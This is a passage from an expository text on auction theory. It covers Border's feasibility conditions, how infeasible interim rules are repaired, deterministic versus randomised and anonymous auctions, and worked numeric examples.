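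The other rule cannot be carried out. It requires the winner to have a value of 5 or 8 in 77.5% of auctions, but both bidders have a 4 in a quarter of auctions, so this can happen in at most 75%. Its winning probabilities still rise with value, a bidder with an 8 wins less often than in the optimal auction, and the seller keeps the item 2.5% of the time.

### Repairing an impossible rule

The simplest repair is to multiply every chance of winning and every average payment by 0.75/0.775, or 30/31. The chances fall to about 0.194, 0.677 and 0.823, and the middle row meets its limit exactly. If several rows fail, the seller multiplies by the smallest ratio of limit to promise.

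Scaling preserves BIC because the incentive constraints are linear. If $P(v)$ is the average payment, honesty requires

$$v\,A(v)-P(v)\;\ge\; v\,A(s)-P(s)$$

for every true value $v$ and false report $s$. Multiplying both sides by 30/31 changes nothing about which is larger. An honest bidder who expected no loss still expects none. If the original rule was only approximately BIC, the gain from lying shrinks by the same factor.

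The repair costs some revenue. For the original chances, Myerson's formula sets average payments of 0.80, 3.30 and 4.50, which imply a revenue of 4.70 that the seller could never have collected. After scaling, she earns about 4.55. She would earn 4.65 if she instead lowered only the chance for a value of 5, from 0.70 to 0.65, and recomputed the payments. Scaling lowers the chance of winning for every value, including a value of 4, which did not contribute to the violation.

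Another option is projection, which replaces the rule with the nearest feasible one. Here it lowers the winning probabilities for values 5 and 8 by 0.025 each and earns 4.575, again with new payments. With the old payments, a bidder with value 5 would gain 0.20 by claiming a value of 4 but only 0.075 by being honest. A repair that changes winning probabilities by unequal amounts must also change the payments.

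### From a feasible rule to an auction

The seller still needs an auction that implements the feasible interim rule. Cai and colleagues build one from ranking rules, in which the seller ranks the possible values, with ties allowed, and refuses to sell below some point in the ranking. For identical bidders, a random mixture of such rankings can produce any feasible interim rule, using at most one more ranking than there are possible values.

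The repaired rule needs three rankings. With probability 13/31, the seller treats 5 and 8 as tied and ranks 4 below them. With probability 11/31, she sells to the bidder with the highest value. With probability 7/31, she does the same but refuses to sell to a bidder with value 4. A bidder with value 8 wins 3/4 of the time under the first ranking and 7/8 of the time under the other two, which averages to the required 0.823. If only winners pay, those with values 4, 5 and 8 pay 4, 4.71 and 5.29 respectively, so nobody pays more than the item is worth to them.

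Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (*Alea Iacta Est*, 2018) use dice instead. Each value has its own die, each bidder independently rolls the die for their value, and the highest positive roll wins. They show that suitable dice exist for every feasible single-item rule and give an efficient way to construct them. Myerson's auction is the case where each die has a single side showing the virtual value.

Border's test doesn't determine which of these auctions to use, and the choice can matter. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, study laboratories that share an instrument without paying for it. Ex-post rules that give a laboratory the same interim chances can protect it very differently when all the others collude against it. Lin and colleagues exclude the rules that protect it poorly by narrowing some pipes in the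 flow network. Each laboratory can then secure at least half of its ideal benefit, whatever the others do. The ideal benefit is what it would get from using the instrument at the times it values most, up to its fair share.

### Ranks instead of values

Border's conditions take a neater form if ranks replace values. A bidder's rank $t$ is the share of possible bidders with lower values, so ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of values. If the highest value always wins, a bidder of rank $t$ beats all $n-1$ rivals with probability $t^{n-1}$. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, show that a symmetric rule $A(t)$ that never falls with rank is feasible exactly when

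$$\int_t^1 A(s)\,ds \;\le\; \int_t^1 s^{\,n-1}\,ds \;=\; \frac{1-t^n}{n}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The efficient rule, which always sells to the bidder with the highest value, weakly majorises every feasible rule. This means that no auction gives more wins to any top share of bidders, such as the top tenth or the top half, than the efficient rule does. Writing this as an inequality for all ranks above $t$ and multiplying both sides by $n$ gives Border's condition. Hart and Reny (2015), in *Implementation of Reduced Form Mechanisms*, connect the test to second-order stochastic dominance, which economists use to compare the riskiness of gambles.

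In the running example, a value of 4 covers the ranks from 0 to 1/2, a value of 5 covers those from 1/2 to 3/4, and a value of 8 covers the rest. Above rank 1/2, the area under the impossible rule is 0.3875, which exceeds the limit of 0.375. The seller only needs to check the ranks where the value changes. Between these ranks, the area is linear in the rank and the limit is concave, so a rule that passes at both ends also passes in between.

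Two bidders with different distributions need a different comparison. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) inverts the function that maps bidder 2's rank to their chance of winning, which gives the rank bidder 2 needs for any given chance. This inverse must weakly majorise bidder 1's rule. Roughgarden's example of winning probabilities that cannot be carried out fails this condition, because the area from 1/2 to 1 is 0.4375 under bidder 1's rule and 0.375 under the inverse.

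### Bidders who differ

With ten different bidders and three values each, Border's general form gives more than a billion choices of sets to check. Checking only level sets, with a separate cut-off for each bidder, reduces that to 59,049, and Cai and colleagues reduce it to thirty.

A single cut-off for all bidders can miss a violation, as their example shows. Bidder 1 has a high value with probability 1/8 and then wins 5/8 of the time. He never wins with a low value. Bidder 2 has a high value half the time and then always wins. With a low value, he wins 3/4 of the time. These probabilities cannot be carried out, because bidder 2's certain win with a high value leaves bidder 1 able to win at most half the time. Yet they pass the test at every common cut-off. The violation appears only when the picked values are exactly the two bidders' high values, and any cut-off low enough to include bidder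 1's high value, at 5/8, also includes bidder 2's low value, at 3/4.

The solution is to multiply each chance of winning, before comparing them, by the probability that the same bidder draws a value with an equal or lower chance. Bidder 1's high value keeps its 5/8 and bidder 2's high value keeps its 1, but bidder 2's low value drops from 3/4 to 3/8. A common cut-off of 1/2 now selects exactly the two high values. Their promised chance of 37/64 exceeds the limit of 36/64, so these winning probabilities cannot be carried out.

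Dughmi and colleagues restate this test without the shading. Their version is correct for identical bidders with a symmetric rule, but a program that uses it would accept this impossible rule.

### What the conditions ask of a network

If a network outputs every bidder's chance of winning for each full list of bids, and those chances add up to at most one, it meets Border's conditions automatically. The network is an ex-post rule, and averaging its outputs over the other bidders' bids gives its interim rule. RegretNet works this way, using a softmax layer to turn scores into chances.

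Applying the test to such a network can even cause false alarms. If a tester estimates the interim chances by drawing random rivals, the estimates will be slightly off, and a good auction meets some of the limits exactly. Even if a network had learned the optimal rule perfectly, roughly half the samples would put the estimated chance for an 8 above its limit of 7/8.

A designer could instead train a network to output the much shorter list of interim winning probabilities and average payments. But the network can output probabilities that no auction can carry out, so the designer has to test the output and repair it. A rule that fails the test violates an inequality that every feasible rule satisfies. The designer can move the rule to the nearest point that satisfies the inequality, test again and add any newly violated inequality to the constraints. A linear program that uses the same test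 finds the best BIC auction directly.

Tang and Wang (2018), in *Optimal Auctions for Negatively Correlated Items*, prove a weighted version of Border's conditions that helps interpret surprising revenue figures. If each value is given a weight of zero or more, the winner's average weight, counting zero when the item stays unsold, cannot exceed the average of the highest weight among the bidders. In the running example, with the ironed virtual values 8/3, 8/3 and 8 as weights, this limit is 5, which is Myerson's maximum revenue. The rule from the opening, with winning chances of 1/3, 1/3 and 1, breaks the limit because its average weight is 16/3.

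So if a designer reports true average revenue above 5 for this example, either the promised chances are infeasible, some bidder can gain by lying, or some honest bidder expects to lose money. A network that outputs chances for full lists of bids rules out infeasibility. If it also guarantees individual rationality, the only remaining explanation is that some bidder can gain by lying.

### Estimated distributions

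The limits depend on how common each value is, which a seller usually has to estimate. The repaired rule reaches one of its limits exactly, so even a small error in the estimate can put it over that limit. If a 5 occurs 26% of the time instead of 25%, and a 4 occurs 49% of the time, the promised chance that the winner has a 5 or an 8 rises to 0.7635, while the limit rises only to 0.7599.

The seller's three-ranking auction still never sells the item twice, but a bidder with a 5 now wins 67.2% of the time, not the promised 67.7%. Since BIC depends on these averages, an auction that was exactly truthful under the estimate may be only approximately truthful in reality.

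*Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) notes that in rank form the limit for $n$ bidders is always $(1-t^n)/n$, whatever the distribution of values. A seller who sets winning probabilities by rank therefore has to test them only once. She still needs an accurate distribution to convert bids into ranks, so errors in estimating it affect that step instead of the test.

### Correlated values

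The flow argument also works when bidders' values are correlated, although the shortcuts require independence. With correlated values, the source pipes carry the joint probabilities of the lists, and the limit is the probability that at least one bidder has a picked value.

Suppose both bidders value the item at 5 half the time, and otherwise one values it at 4 and the other at 8. Let the winning probabilities be 0.10 for a bidder with value 4, 0.60 for value 5 and 0.70 for value 8. The level sets all pass, with totals of 0.35 against a limit of 0.5 for {8}, 0.95 against 1 for {5, 8}, and 1 against 1 for all values. But when both bidders have value 5, each is supposed to win 60% of the time, which is impossible because only one can win. Of all the sets of values, only {5} fails the test, with a total of 0.60 against a limit of 0.5.

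With a few bidders, the seller can run a standard max-flow algorithm on the full network of lists, but the network becomes too large when there are many. Interim rules are also less useful here because a liar's chance of winning differs from that of an honest bidder with the same bid. The interim chances and average payments therefore no longer show whether a bidder gains by lying.

### Beyond a single item

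Cai and colleagues show that if bidders value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, an interim rule is feasible exactly when it passes the single-item test for each item separately. A bidder's type is then a full list of item values, and the chance of getting one item may depend on all of them. This result gives an algorithm that finds the best BIC auction in time polynomial in the number of types. However, the number of types can be enormous, since ten items with three possible values each give 59,049 types per bidder. The best BIC auction may also earn more revenue than any DSIC and individually rational auction can, as in a two-item setting that Tang and Wang describe.

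*Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction* (2012) extends the test to sellers with several identical units. If there are $k$ units and each bidder wants one, the limit is the average value of the smaller of $k$ and the number of bidders with picked values. The paper also covers matroids, a broad family of rules about which bidders can win together, but the limits can then be very hard to compute.

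Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2018), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, explain why Border's theorem has few extensions. They show that, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false, the feasible rules for several simple problems cannot be described by a set of linear inequalities that a computer can quickly recognise and check one at a time. This holds even if the set is allowed to be exponentially large, as Border's is.

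One of these problems is whether to build a bridge that everyone can use. Person $i$ values it at either 0 or a known amount $a_i$, with equal probability. In Myerson's theory, the optimal rule adds $a_i$ for each person who values the bridge, subtracts $a_i$ for each who doesn't, and builds if the total is positive. The average revenue is half the average absolute value of $\pm a_1 \pm a_2 \pm \dots \pm a_n$ over all combinations of signs. For amounts of 1, 2 and 3, the average revenue is 1.5. For fifty people there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that computing the exact average is as hard as the hardest counting problems, such as counting the solutions of a logical puzzle.

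A Border-type test would make that computation much easier. The seller could maximise revenue with a linear program, using the test to decide which rules are allowed, and would need only a way to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a puzzle has any solution. Most complexity theorists believe that counting a puzzle's solutions is harder than deciding whether it has one. The same argument applies to bidders who each want a particular pair of items, to auctions of several items in which each bidder wants only one, and to some matroids.

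The barrier isn't absolute. In *Symmetric reduced form voting*, Lang and Mishra (2023) consider $n$ people who choose between two options. If the rule must treat voters alike, $2(n+1)$ inequalities are enough to test whether the probabilities can be carried out. This holds even when preferences are correlated, provided that swapping voters doesn't change the joint probabilities of their preferences, because only the number of supporters then matters.

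Approximation also avoids the barrier. Gopalan and colleagues point to earlier work on tests that accept only rules close to a feasible one. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, these tests can be used to compute, in polynomial time, an auction whose revenue is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, though bidders may gain up to $\varepsilon$ by lying.

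## Deciding whether the winner may be drawn by lot

In the running example, two bidders have values of 4, 5 or 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the optimal auction tosses a coin when both have low values (4 or 5) or both have an 8. A seller who may not use lotteries can give all these ties to bidder 1 and still earn 5. The bidders then face these prices:

| Rival's bid | Price offered to bidder 1 | Price offered to bidder 2 |
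|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | No offer |

With probability ¾, bidder 2 has a low value and bidder 1 buys at 4. With probability ¼, bidder 2 has a value of 8 and the item sells for 8, to bidder 1 if his value is also 8 and to bidder 2 otherwise. Expected revenue is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5. The auction is DSIC because a bidder's own bid never affects the price he faces.

The same method works for any number of bidders with independent values, since bidders tie only when their ironed virtual values are equal. But the fixed order must not depend on the bids, because always breaking a tie in favour of a bid of 5 over a bid of 4 would undo the ironing.

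The fixed order changes what the bidders gain. With the coin, a bidder with a value of 8 gains 1.50 on average and a bidder with a value of 5 gains 0.375. Under the fixed order, these gains double for bidder 1, while bidder 2 gains nothing at any value. If bidder 2 stopped coming for that reason, the seller could earn at most 4 from bidder 1 alone. A seller who holds the auction every day could restore both bidders' average gains without a coin by favouring them on alternate days.

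### Using the bids as a coin

*Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that a seller who needs only BIC can remove the lottery from a single auction. For any BIC auction with lotteries, there is a deterministic BIC auction that gives every bidder the same interim chance of winning and the same average gain at every value. The theorem requires at least two bidders, independent values, and distributions in which no single value has positive probability.

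An example in *A Foundation of Deterministic Mechanisms* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of that work, shows how the bids can replace the coin. Two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bidder in the upper half beats a bidder in the lower half, and a coin decides if both are in the same half. A bidder in the upper half therefore wins 3/4 of the time and one in the lower half 1/4 of the time. To remove the coin, the seller splits each half into two quarters. When both bidders are in the same half, bidder 1 wins if they are also in the same quarter, and bidder 2 wins otherwise. Neither bidder knows the other's quarter, so each still sees an even chance of winning when both are in the same half.

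The general proof starts with the set of all rules that have the same interim chances as the original. An extreme point of this set is a rule that is not a mixture of two others in the set. If a rule in the set uses a lottery over some range of values, the seller can shift a little probability from one bidder to another at some lists of values and back at others, without changing any interim chance. She can also make the opposite shifts. The rule is then the midpoint of two other rules in the set, so it is not an extreme point. The set does have extreme points, so these must be deterministic.

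The new auction is truthful only on average. Suppose winners from the upper half pay 1/3 and winners from the lower half pay nothing, so average payments are the same as in the coin version. If bidder 1 has a value of 0.8 and learns that the rival has bid 0.6, an honest bid will lose, but a bid of 0.6 will win and gain him about 0.47.

Other theorems go in the opposite direction, from BIC to DSIC. Manelli and Vincent proved in 2010 that every BIC auction of a single item with independent values has a DSIC counterpart with the same interim payoffs. Gershkov and colleagues extended this in 2013 to a wider class of collective decisions. Their method picks the rule that spreads the chances most evenly among all rules with the same interim chances. In the example with quarters, that rule uses the coin toss again.

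The table compares three ways to settle ties in that example, including a fixed order that always favours bidder 1:

| How ties are settled | Revenue | Bidder 1's average gain | Bidder 2's average gain | Largest gain from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 0 |
| Comparing quarters | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 2/3 |
| Always bidder 1 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 1/16 | 0 |

### No deterministic and truthful copy

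No deterministic DSIC auction can give bidders the same interim payoffs as the coin. Frank Yang and Kai Hao Yang prove this in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* for decisions with two agents and two alternatives. A two-bidder auction that always sells the item fits this case because the two alternatives are the two possible winners. If such an auction is deterministic and DSIC, any other auction with the same interim payoffs must choose the same winner at every pair of values, except for pairs with total probability zero.

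The proof gives each bidder a score that rises with the bidder's value, chosen so that bidder 1 wins exactly when his score is higher. It then adds up bidder 1's score minus bidder 2's over all the cases in which bidder 1 wins. The deterministic rule maximizes this total because it includes every positive difference and no negative one. The total depends only on the interim chances, so any rule with the same chances also reaches the maximum. Only one rule can reach it, so no other rule has the same interim chances.

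The result changes if the seller can keep the item. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions*, give an exact test for two bidders whose chances of winning rise strictly with their ranks. Let $\hat x_1(q)$ and $\hat x_2(q)$ be the bidders' chances of winning at rank $q$. A deterministic DSIC auction can produce these chances exactly when

$$\hat x_2\bigl(\hat x_1(q)\bigr) \le q \quad\text{for every } q.$$

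The proof first rearranges the wins so that bidder 1 with rank $q$ beats bidder 2 exactly when bidder 2's rank is below $\hat x_1(q)$. If bidder 2 ranks just below that point, he loses to bidder 1 at rank $q$, and so can beat bidder 1 only at ranks below $q$.

Suppose the higher-ranked bidder wins with probability equal to his rank, and the item otherwise stays unsold. A bidder of rank $q$ then wins with probability $q^2$, which passes the test because $q^4 \le q$. A deterministic auction can give the same chances by letting a bidder win whenever the square of his rank exceeds his rival's rank. Suppose instead that the seller runs a second-price auction half the time and raffles the item between the two bidders the other half. A bidder of rank $q$ then wins with probability $\frac14+\frac q2$, and the test fails at the lowest rank, where the left side is 3/8 and the right side is 0.

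Raffles are especially hard for deterministic auctions to copy. Liu and colleagues show that a deterministic DSIC auction can give three bidders fixed chances $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ of winning, whatever their values, only if $1-c_1-c_2-c_3 \ge 2\sqrt{c_1c_2c_3}$. A fair raffle gives each bidder a 1/3 chance, but such an auction can give all three an equal chance of at most 1/4. In an auction that achieves 1/4, bidder 1 wins if bidder 2's value is in the lower half of the distribution and bidder 3's is in the upper half. Bidder 2 wins if bidder 3's is in the lower half and bidder 1's in the upper, and bidder 3 wins if bidder 1's is in the lower half and bidder 2's in the upper. The item stays unsold when all three values are in the same half.

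When bidders have finitely many possible values, even a deterministic BIC copy may not exist. In the running example, a bidder with value 8 wins with probability 7/8 when the coin is used. The rival's values have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so without a lottery the probability of winning would have to be a multiple of 1/4.

When bidders have finitely many possible values, deterministic BIC and deterministic DSIC auctions can also differ in the combinations of revenue and welfare they achieve, where welfare is the average value of the item to whoever gets it. Liu and colleagues checked all 19,683 deterministic rules for two bidders with values of 1, 10 and 100, which have probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. Deterministic BIC auctions can achieve one efficient combination, welfare of 96.2275 and revenue of 85, that deterministic DSIC auctions cannot. In one auction that achieves it, a bidder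 whose rival has a value of 1 wins with a value of 1, loses with 10 and wins with 100. A seller who cares mainly about revenue would instead sell only at a price of 100, which would raise revenue to 96 and lower welfare only slightly, to 96.

The difference disappears for many continuous distributions. Liu and colleagues prove that in Myerson's regular case, where virtual values rise with values, a deterministic DSIC auction can achieve any efficient combination of revenue and welfare that a BIC auction with lotteries can. If the bidders' values all follow the same uniform distribution, it can also match the inefficient combinations.

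### Replacing a learned lottery

A seller who wants only revenue does not need to copy the lottery's payoffs. Revenue is linear in the interim chances of winning, so some extreme point among the interim rules maximises it, and Yang and Yang show that with two bidders every extreme point comes from a deterministic DSIC auction. In such an auction, bidder 1 wins if his rank clears both a hurdle set by bidder 2's rank and a fixed minimum. Bidder 2 wins if bidder 1 misses the hurdle, and the seller keeps the item if bidder 1 clears the hurdle but not the minimum.

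This is consistent with the impossibility result because a lottery auction is a mixture of such extreme points. The coin version of the running example mixes the auction that always favours bidder 1 with the one that always favours bidder 2. Neither auction gives the bidders the same gains as the mixture, but both auctions earn 5.

With two bidders, the seller can turn a DSIC lottery auction into a deterministic one by choosing a cut-off $r$ between 0 and 1. Let $a_1(b)$ and $a_2(b)$ be the bidders' chances of winning the lottery auction when the bids are $b$. The seller sells to bidder 1 if $a_1(b)\ge r$ and to bidder 2 if $a_2(b) > 1-r$. She never sells to both, because their chances would then add up to more than 1. A winner who raises his bid still wins, so the new auction is DSIC if winners pay the lowest bid that would have won.

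If the seller drew $r$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, each bidder would win exactly as often as in the lottery auction for every list of bids. The lottery auction therefore earns no more than the average revenue over all cut-offs, so some cut-off earns at least as much.

The choice of cut-off affects revenue. Suppose a network has almost learned the optimal auction for the running example, but gives a bidder with value 5 a 0.6 chance of winning against a bidder with value 4, when the chance should be 0.5. With payments from Myerson's formula, this lottery earns 4.975. Giving the item to whichever bidder has the higher chance, a cut-off of 0.5, makes a 5 always beat a 4 and lowers revenue to 4.875. A cut-off of 0.3 gives every tie between low values to bidder 1 and earns the optimal revenue of 5.

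The method requires that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. A trained network that is only nearly truthful can break this condition and would need repair before the method could be used.

### Correlated values

The cut-off argument doesn't assume that values are independent, so with two bidders, correlated values give the seller no reason to use a lottery, provided the auction must be DSIC and no honest bidder may ever lose money. Suppose both bidders value the item at 5 half the time, and otherwise one values it at 4 and the other at 8. The seller can offer the item to bidder 1 for 5 if bidder 2 bids 5, and to either bidder for 8 if the other bids 4. She earns 6.50 on average, which equals the average of the higher value and is therefore the most any auction could earn.

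Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010), in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, give a fast algorithm for finding the best deterministic auction for two bidders. For each pair of bids, it computes how much the seller would gain by adding that pair to bidder 1's wins, and how much by adding it to bidder 2's. Some of these choices conflict. For example, if bidder 1 wins at (4, 8), he must also win at (5, 8), since a higher bid cannot make him lose. If bidder 2 wins at (5, 5), she must also win at (5, 8), so the seller cannot make both choices. Because every conflict is between a win for bidder 1 and a win for bidder 2, a standard network-flow method can find the most valuable set of choices without conflicts. The running time grows with the cube of the number of possible pairs of values.

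Papadimitriou and Pierrakos prove that the problem is NP-hard with three or more bidders, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even finding an auction guaranteed to come very close to the optimum is hard. Guo and colleagues also cite Caragiannis and colleagues (2016) for this second result.

Allowing lotteries makes the best auction easier to compute. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010) show in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* that an algorithm can find the best lottery auction in time polynomial in the number of possible lists of values. They also give a fast way to find a deterministic auction that earns at least three-fifths of the best deterministic revenue, and conclude that the gap between the two kinds of auction is relatively small.

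The gap may be much smaller in practice. Guo and colleagues' trained deterministic auctions earned on average 0.26% less than an upper bound on revenue in one set of tests on correlated distributions. That bound also applies to truthful lotteries, because such a lottery amounts to offering a bidder a random price once the other bids are fixed. Banning lotteries therefore cost at most about 0.26% of revenue on average for those distributions.

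### Several items

Lotteries can raise revenue even with a single buyer if the seller has more than one item. Suppose an airline sells a morning flight and an evening flight to a passenger who wants only one of them. The passenger is equally likely to be one of three types:

| Passenger | Value of morning flight | Value of evening flight |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 8 | 0 |
| Evening only | 0 | 8 |
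| Flexible | 5 | 5 |

If both flights cost 8, the flexible passenger stays at home and average revenue is 16/3, or about 5.33. If both cost 5, revenue is 5. Charging 5 for one flight and 8 for the other earns (5 + 5 + 8)/3 = 6. This is the best deterministic menu, because the only prices worth considering are 5 and 8, and offering only one flight earns at most 10/3.

Now the airline charges 8 for either flight and adds a third ticket, which costs 5 and puts the passenger on one of the two flights by coin toss. The flexible passenger buys it. This ticket is worth 4 on average to a passenger who can use only one of the flights, so he would not pay 5 for it. Revenue rises to (8 + 8 + 5)/3 = 7, which is everything the passengers are willing to pay.

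The advantage can be far larger than in this example. Chawla, Malec and Sivan (2010), in *The power of randomness in Bayesian optimal mechanism design*, cite a result by Briest and colleagues that the advantage has no upper limit, even for one buyer choosing among four services. However, that result relies on an unnatural correlation between the buyer's values for the services. Chawla and colleagues prove that lotteries can multiply revenue by at most 4 if those values are independent, and by at most 8 under one natural kind of positive correlation.

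Selling over time can have a similar effect. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2014) studies a seller who offers one item today and another tomorrow. In its example, a buyer with a higher value today pays more for the first item but has a better chance of getting the second one free. The seller cannot adjust this reward gradually without lotteries. The paper proves that the ratio of lottery revenue to deterministic revenue can reach $(\log v^*)^{1/3}/7$, where $v^*$ is the buyer's largest possible value. This formula exceeds 1 only if $v^*$ is above $10^{100}$, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is at realistic prices.

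The equivalence theorem of Chen and colleagues also covers several items, and implies that lotteries add no revenue when there are several buyers with independent, continuously distributed values. In the flight example, adding a second passenger who would pay almost nothing could be enough to replace the lottery. The airline could assign the first passenger's cheap ticket to the morning flight if the second passenger's value is in the lower half of its range, and to the evening flight otherwise. The first passenger's values would also have to vary slightly, because the theorem applies only when no exact value has positive probability.

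This works only while the first passenger doesn't know the second one's report. A morning-only passenger who learned that the cheap ticket was for the morning flight would buy it for 5 and save 3. If the airline requires DSIC, the first passenger faces an ordinary deterministic menu for each report by the second. The airline can then earn at most 6 from him, so the ban on lotteries again costs it almost 1.

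### Whether bidders will accept a lottery

In the coin version of the running example, losing bidders have particular reason to distrust the draw, because the seller could favour a friend in a tie without losing revenue. Yang and Yang count it as an advantage that deterministic rules need no credible randomising device.

An unfair draw can also cost the seller money. Suppose the airline always puts passengers with the cheap ticket on the emptier evening flight. Once evening-only passengers notice, they will buy that ticket for 5 instead of paying 8. Average revenue then falls from 7 to 6, an amount the airline could have earned without a lottery.

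Bidders may also find lotteries unfamiliar. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, note that when ironing is needed, the best auction that treats bidders alike sometimes has to choose the winner at random. They suggest that bidders' experience of standard auctions does not carry over to such auctions, and that this is why sellers avoid them despite the higher revenue in theory. This explanation comes from a theoretical model, so measuring the size of the effect would require experiments or market data.

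Deterministic rules are already common in online advertising. Duan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition*, attribute this to the rules being easier to interpret and implement. Liu and colleagues add that the need for transparency, compliance or simple operation may rule out lotteries in antique auctions and spectrum sales. A seller with one item and bidders whose values are independent loses no revenue by avoiding lotteries, as long as she may favour one bidder over another in a tie.

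## Deciding whether bidders must be treated alike

In the running example, two bidders have values of 4, 5 or 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and no truthful auction earns more than 5 on average. The seller can earn 5 without a lottery if she treats 4 and 5 as tied and gives every tie to bidder 1. But a public agency is not allowed to favour a firm by name, and if a platform did so, its other large customers would soon complain. Such sellers need an anonymous auction, in which swapping two bids swaps the outcomes.

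### Identical bidders

If all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, requiring anonymity alone does not reduce the seller's optimal revenue. The seller can take any optimal auction, even one that treats bidders differently, and shuffle the bidders' names at random before running it. Tzamos and Wilkens build their theory of anonymous auctions on this step. Because the bidders are interchangeable, every assignment of names earns the same expected revenue, so the shuffle doesn't change it. A bidder who cannot gain by lying under any assignment cannot gain on average either. Similarly, if an auction is nearly truthful, so that no bidder can gain more than ε by lying before the shuffle, none can afterwards.

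Shuffling the fixed order from the running example gives each bidder priority half the time. A bidder with an 8 who faces a low bid (4 or 5) pays 4 if she has priority and 8 if she does not, for an average of 6. Two low bidders each win half the time. The coin version has the same winning chances and average payments, so shuffling restores the lottery that the fixed order removed.

The seller could hold the draw in public before anyone bids, which makes it harder to rig because she doesn't yet know which result would suit her. However, the auction that follows openly favours whoever won the draw.

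Shuffling also works for a seller who knows too little to tell the bidders apart. In *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, the seller knows only one anonymous statistic, such as the distribution of the highest value, and maximizes her revenue in the worst case consistent with it. The bidders may differ, but shuffling their names never lowers her worst-case revenue, because the statistic doesn't depend on which bidder is which.

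The argument works only if revenue is linear in each bidder's chance of winning. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* discusses an example by Gershkov and colleagues in which bidders can spend money before the auction to raise their own values. Suppose it costs $ba^2/2$ to raise a value by $a$. A bidder who will win with probability $q$ then chooses $a = q/b$, for a net benefit of $q^2/(2b)$. If two bidders each win half the time, the total net benefit is $1/(4b)$. If one of them always wins, it is $1/(2b)$, twice as much, and the seller can collect it. When the bidders' initial values are uniform between 0 and 1 and $b$ is below 0.5, the optimal auction has to treat identical bidders differently.

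### Why anonymous auctions need lotteries

Revenue from a single item is normally linear in the allocation rule, so it is maximised by some extreme point, a feasible rule that is not a mixture of two others. Kleiner and colleagues described these extreme points in 2021 for the case where identical bidders must be treated identically. Each has a cut-off rank, below which a bidder never wins, and a set of separate intervals above it. Above the cut-off but outside the intervals, a bidder of rank $t$ facing $n-1$ others wins with probability $t^{n-1}$, as if the highest value always won. Within an interval, every bidder has the same chance of winning, equal to the average of $t^{n-1}$ over the interval. In the running example, the values 4 and 5 cover the ranks from 0 to 3/4. The average of $t$ over that range is 3/8, which is the chance of winning that Myerson's auction gives bidders with those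 values.

Extreme points can take only these shapes because the rule must be flat wherever Border's limit does not bind. If the chance of winning rose there, the seller could tilt the rule slightly in either direction, which would make it the midpoint of two other feasible rules.

The seller needs a way to choose among bidders whose values fall in the same flat stretch. She can give them random priority numbers, or she can replace each one's rank with a random draw from the stretch and sell to the highest, a method that Kleiner and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey. Both methods are DSIC with suitable payments, because changing a bid within the stretch has no effect and raising it above the stretch never lowers the bidder's chance of winning.

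The rules with lotteries are sometimes needed, because for each extreme point at which the item always sells, there is some linear objective that only that rule maximises.

If the seller may treat bidders differently, every extreme point comes from a deterministic auction. *Reduced Forms* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2026) extends this result from two bidders to any number. The auction converts each bidder's value into a score, the highest positive score wins, and ties for first place have probability zero. The paper also shows that no other auction produces the same interim chances of winning, and that a bidder's rank multiplied by his chance of winning always works as a score.

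The fixed order in the running example illustrates this, with the ranks for each value spread over its share of the population. Bidder 1 wins 3/4 of the time with a low value and always wins with an 8. Bidder 2 never wins with a low value and wins 3/4 of the time with an 8. The scores are as follows:

| Bidder and value | Ranks | Chance of winning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1, value 8 | 3/4 to 1 | 1 | 3/4 to 1 |
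| Bidder 2, value 8 | 3/4 to 1 | 3/4 | 9/16 to 3/4 |
| Bidder 1, value 4 or 5 | 0 to 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 to 9/16 |
| Bidder 2, value 4 or 5 | 0 to 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The coin version is a mixture of this auction and its mirror image, so it is not an extreme point when both are allowed. Anonymity rules both out, so the coin version is no longer a mixture of other allowed auctions and becomes an extreme point.

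### Four requirements that clash

In the running example, no auction is optimal, deterministic, anonymous and DSIC. A deterministic DSIC auction offers each bidder a price that depends only on the rival's bid, and anonymity means both bidders face the same price list. Neither bidder can win when the bids are equal, so the price against a rival's bid of 4 must be above 4, the price against a bid of 5 must be above 5, and a bidder whose rival bids 8 can never win.

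When the other bidder bids 4, the best price is 5, which earns 2.50 on average, compared with 2 for a price of 8. When the other bidder bids 5, the only useful price is 8, which earns 2. Each bidder therefore pays $\frac12\times2.50+\frac14\times2 = 1.75$ on average, and the seller earns 3.50 instead of 5.

Part of this loss comes from exact ties, which almost never happen when values vary continuously. But the conflict remains whenever the distribution has a pooled interval with a positive ironed virtual value. The proof for two bidders with the same continuous distribution is as follows.

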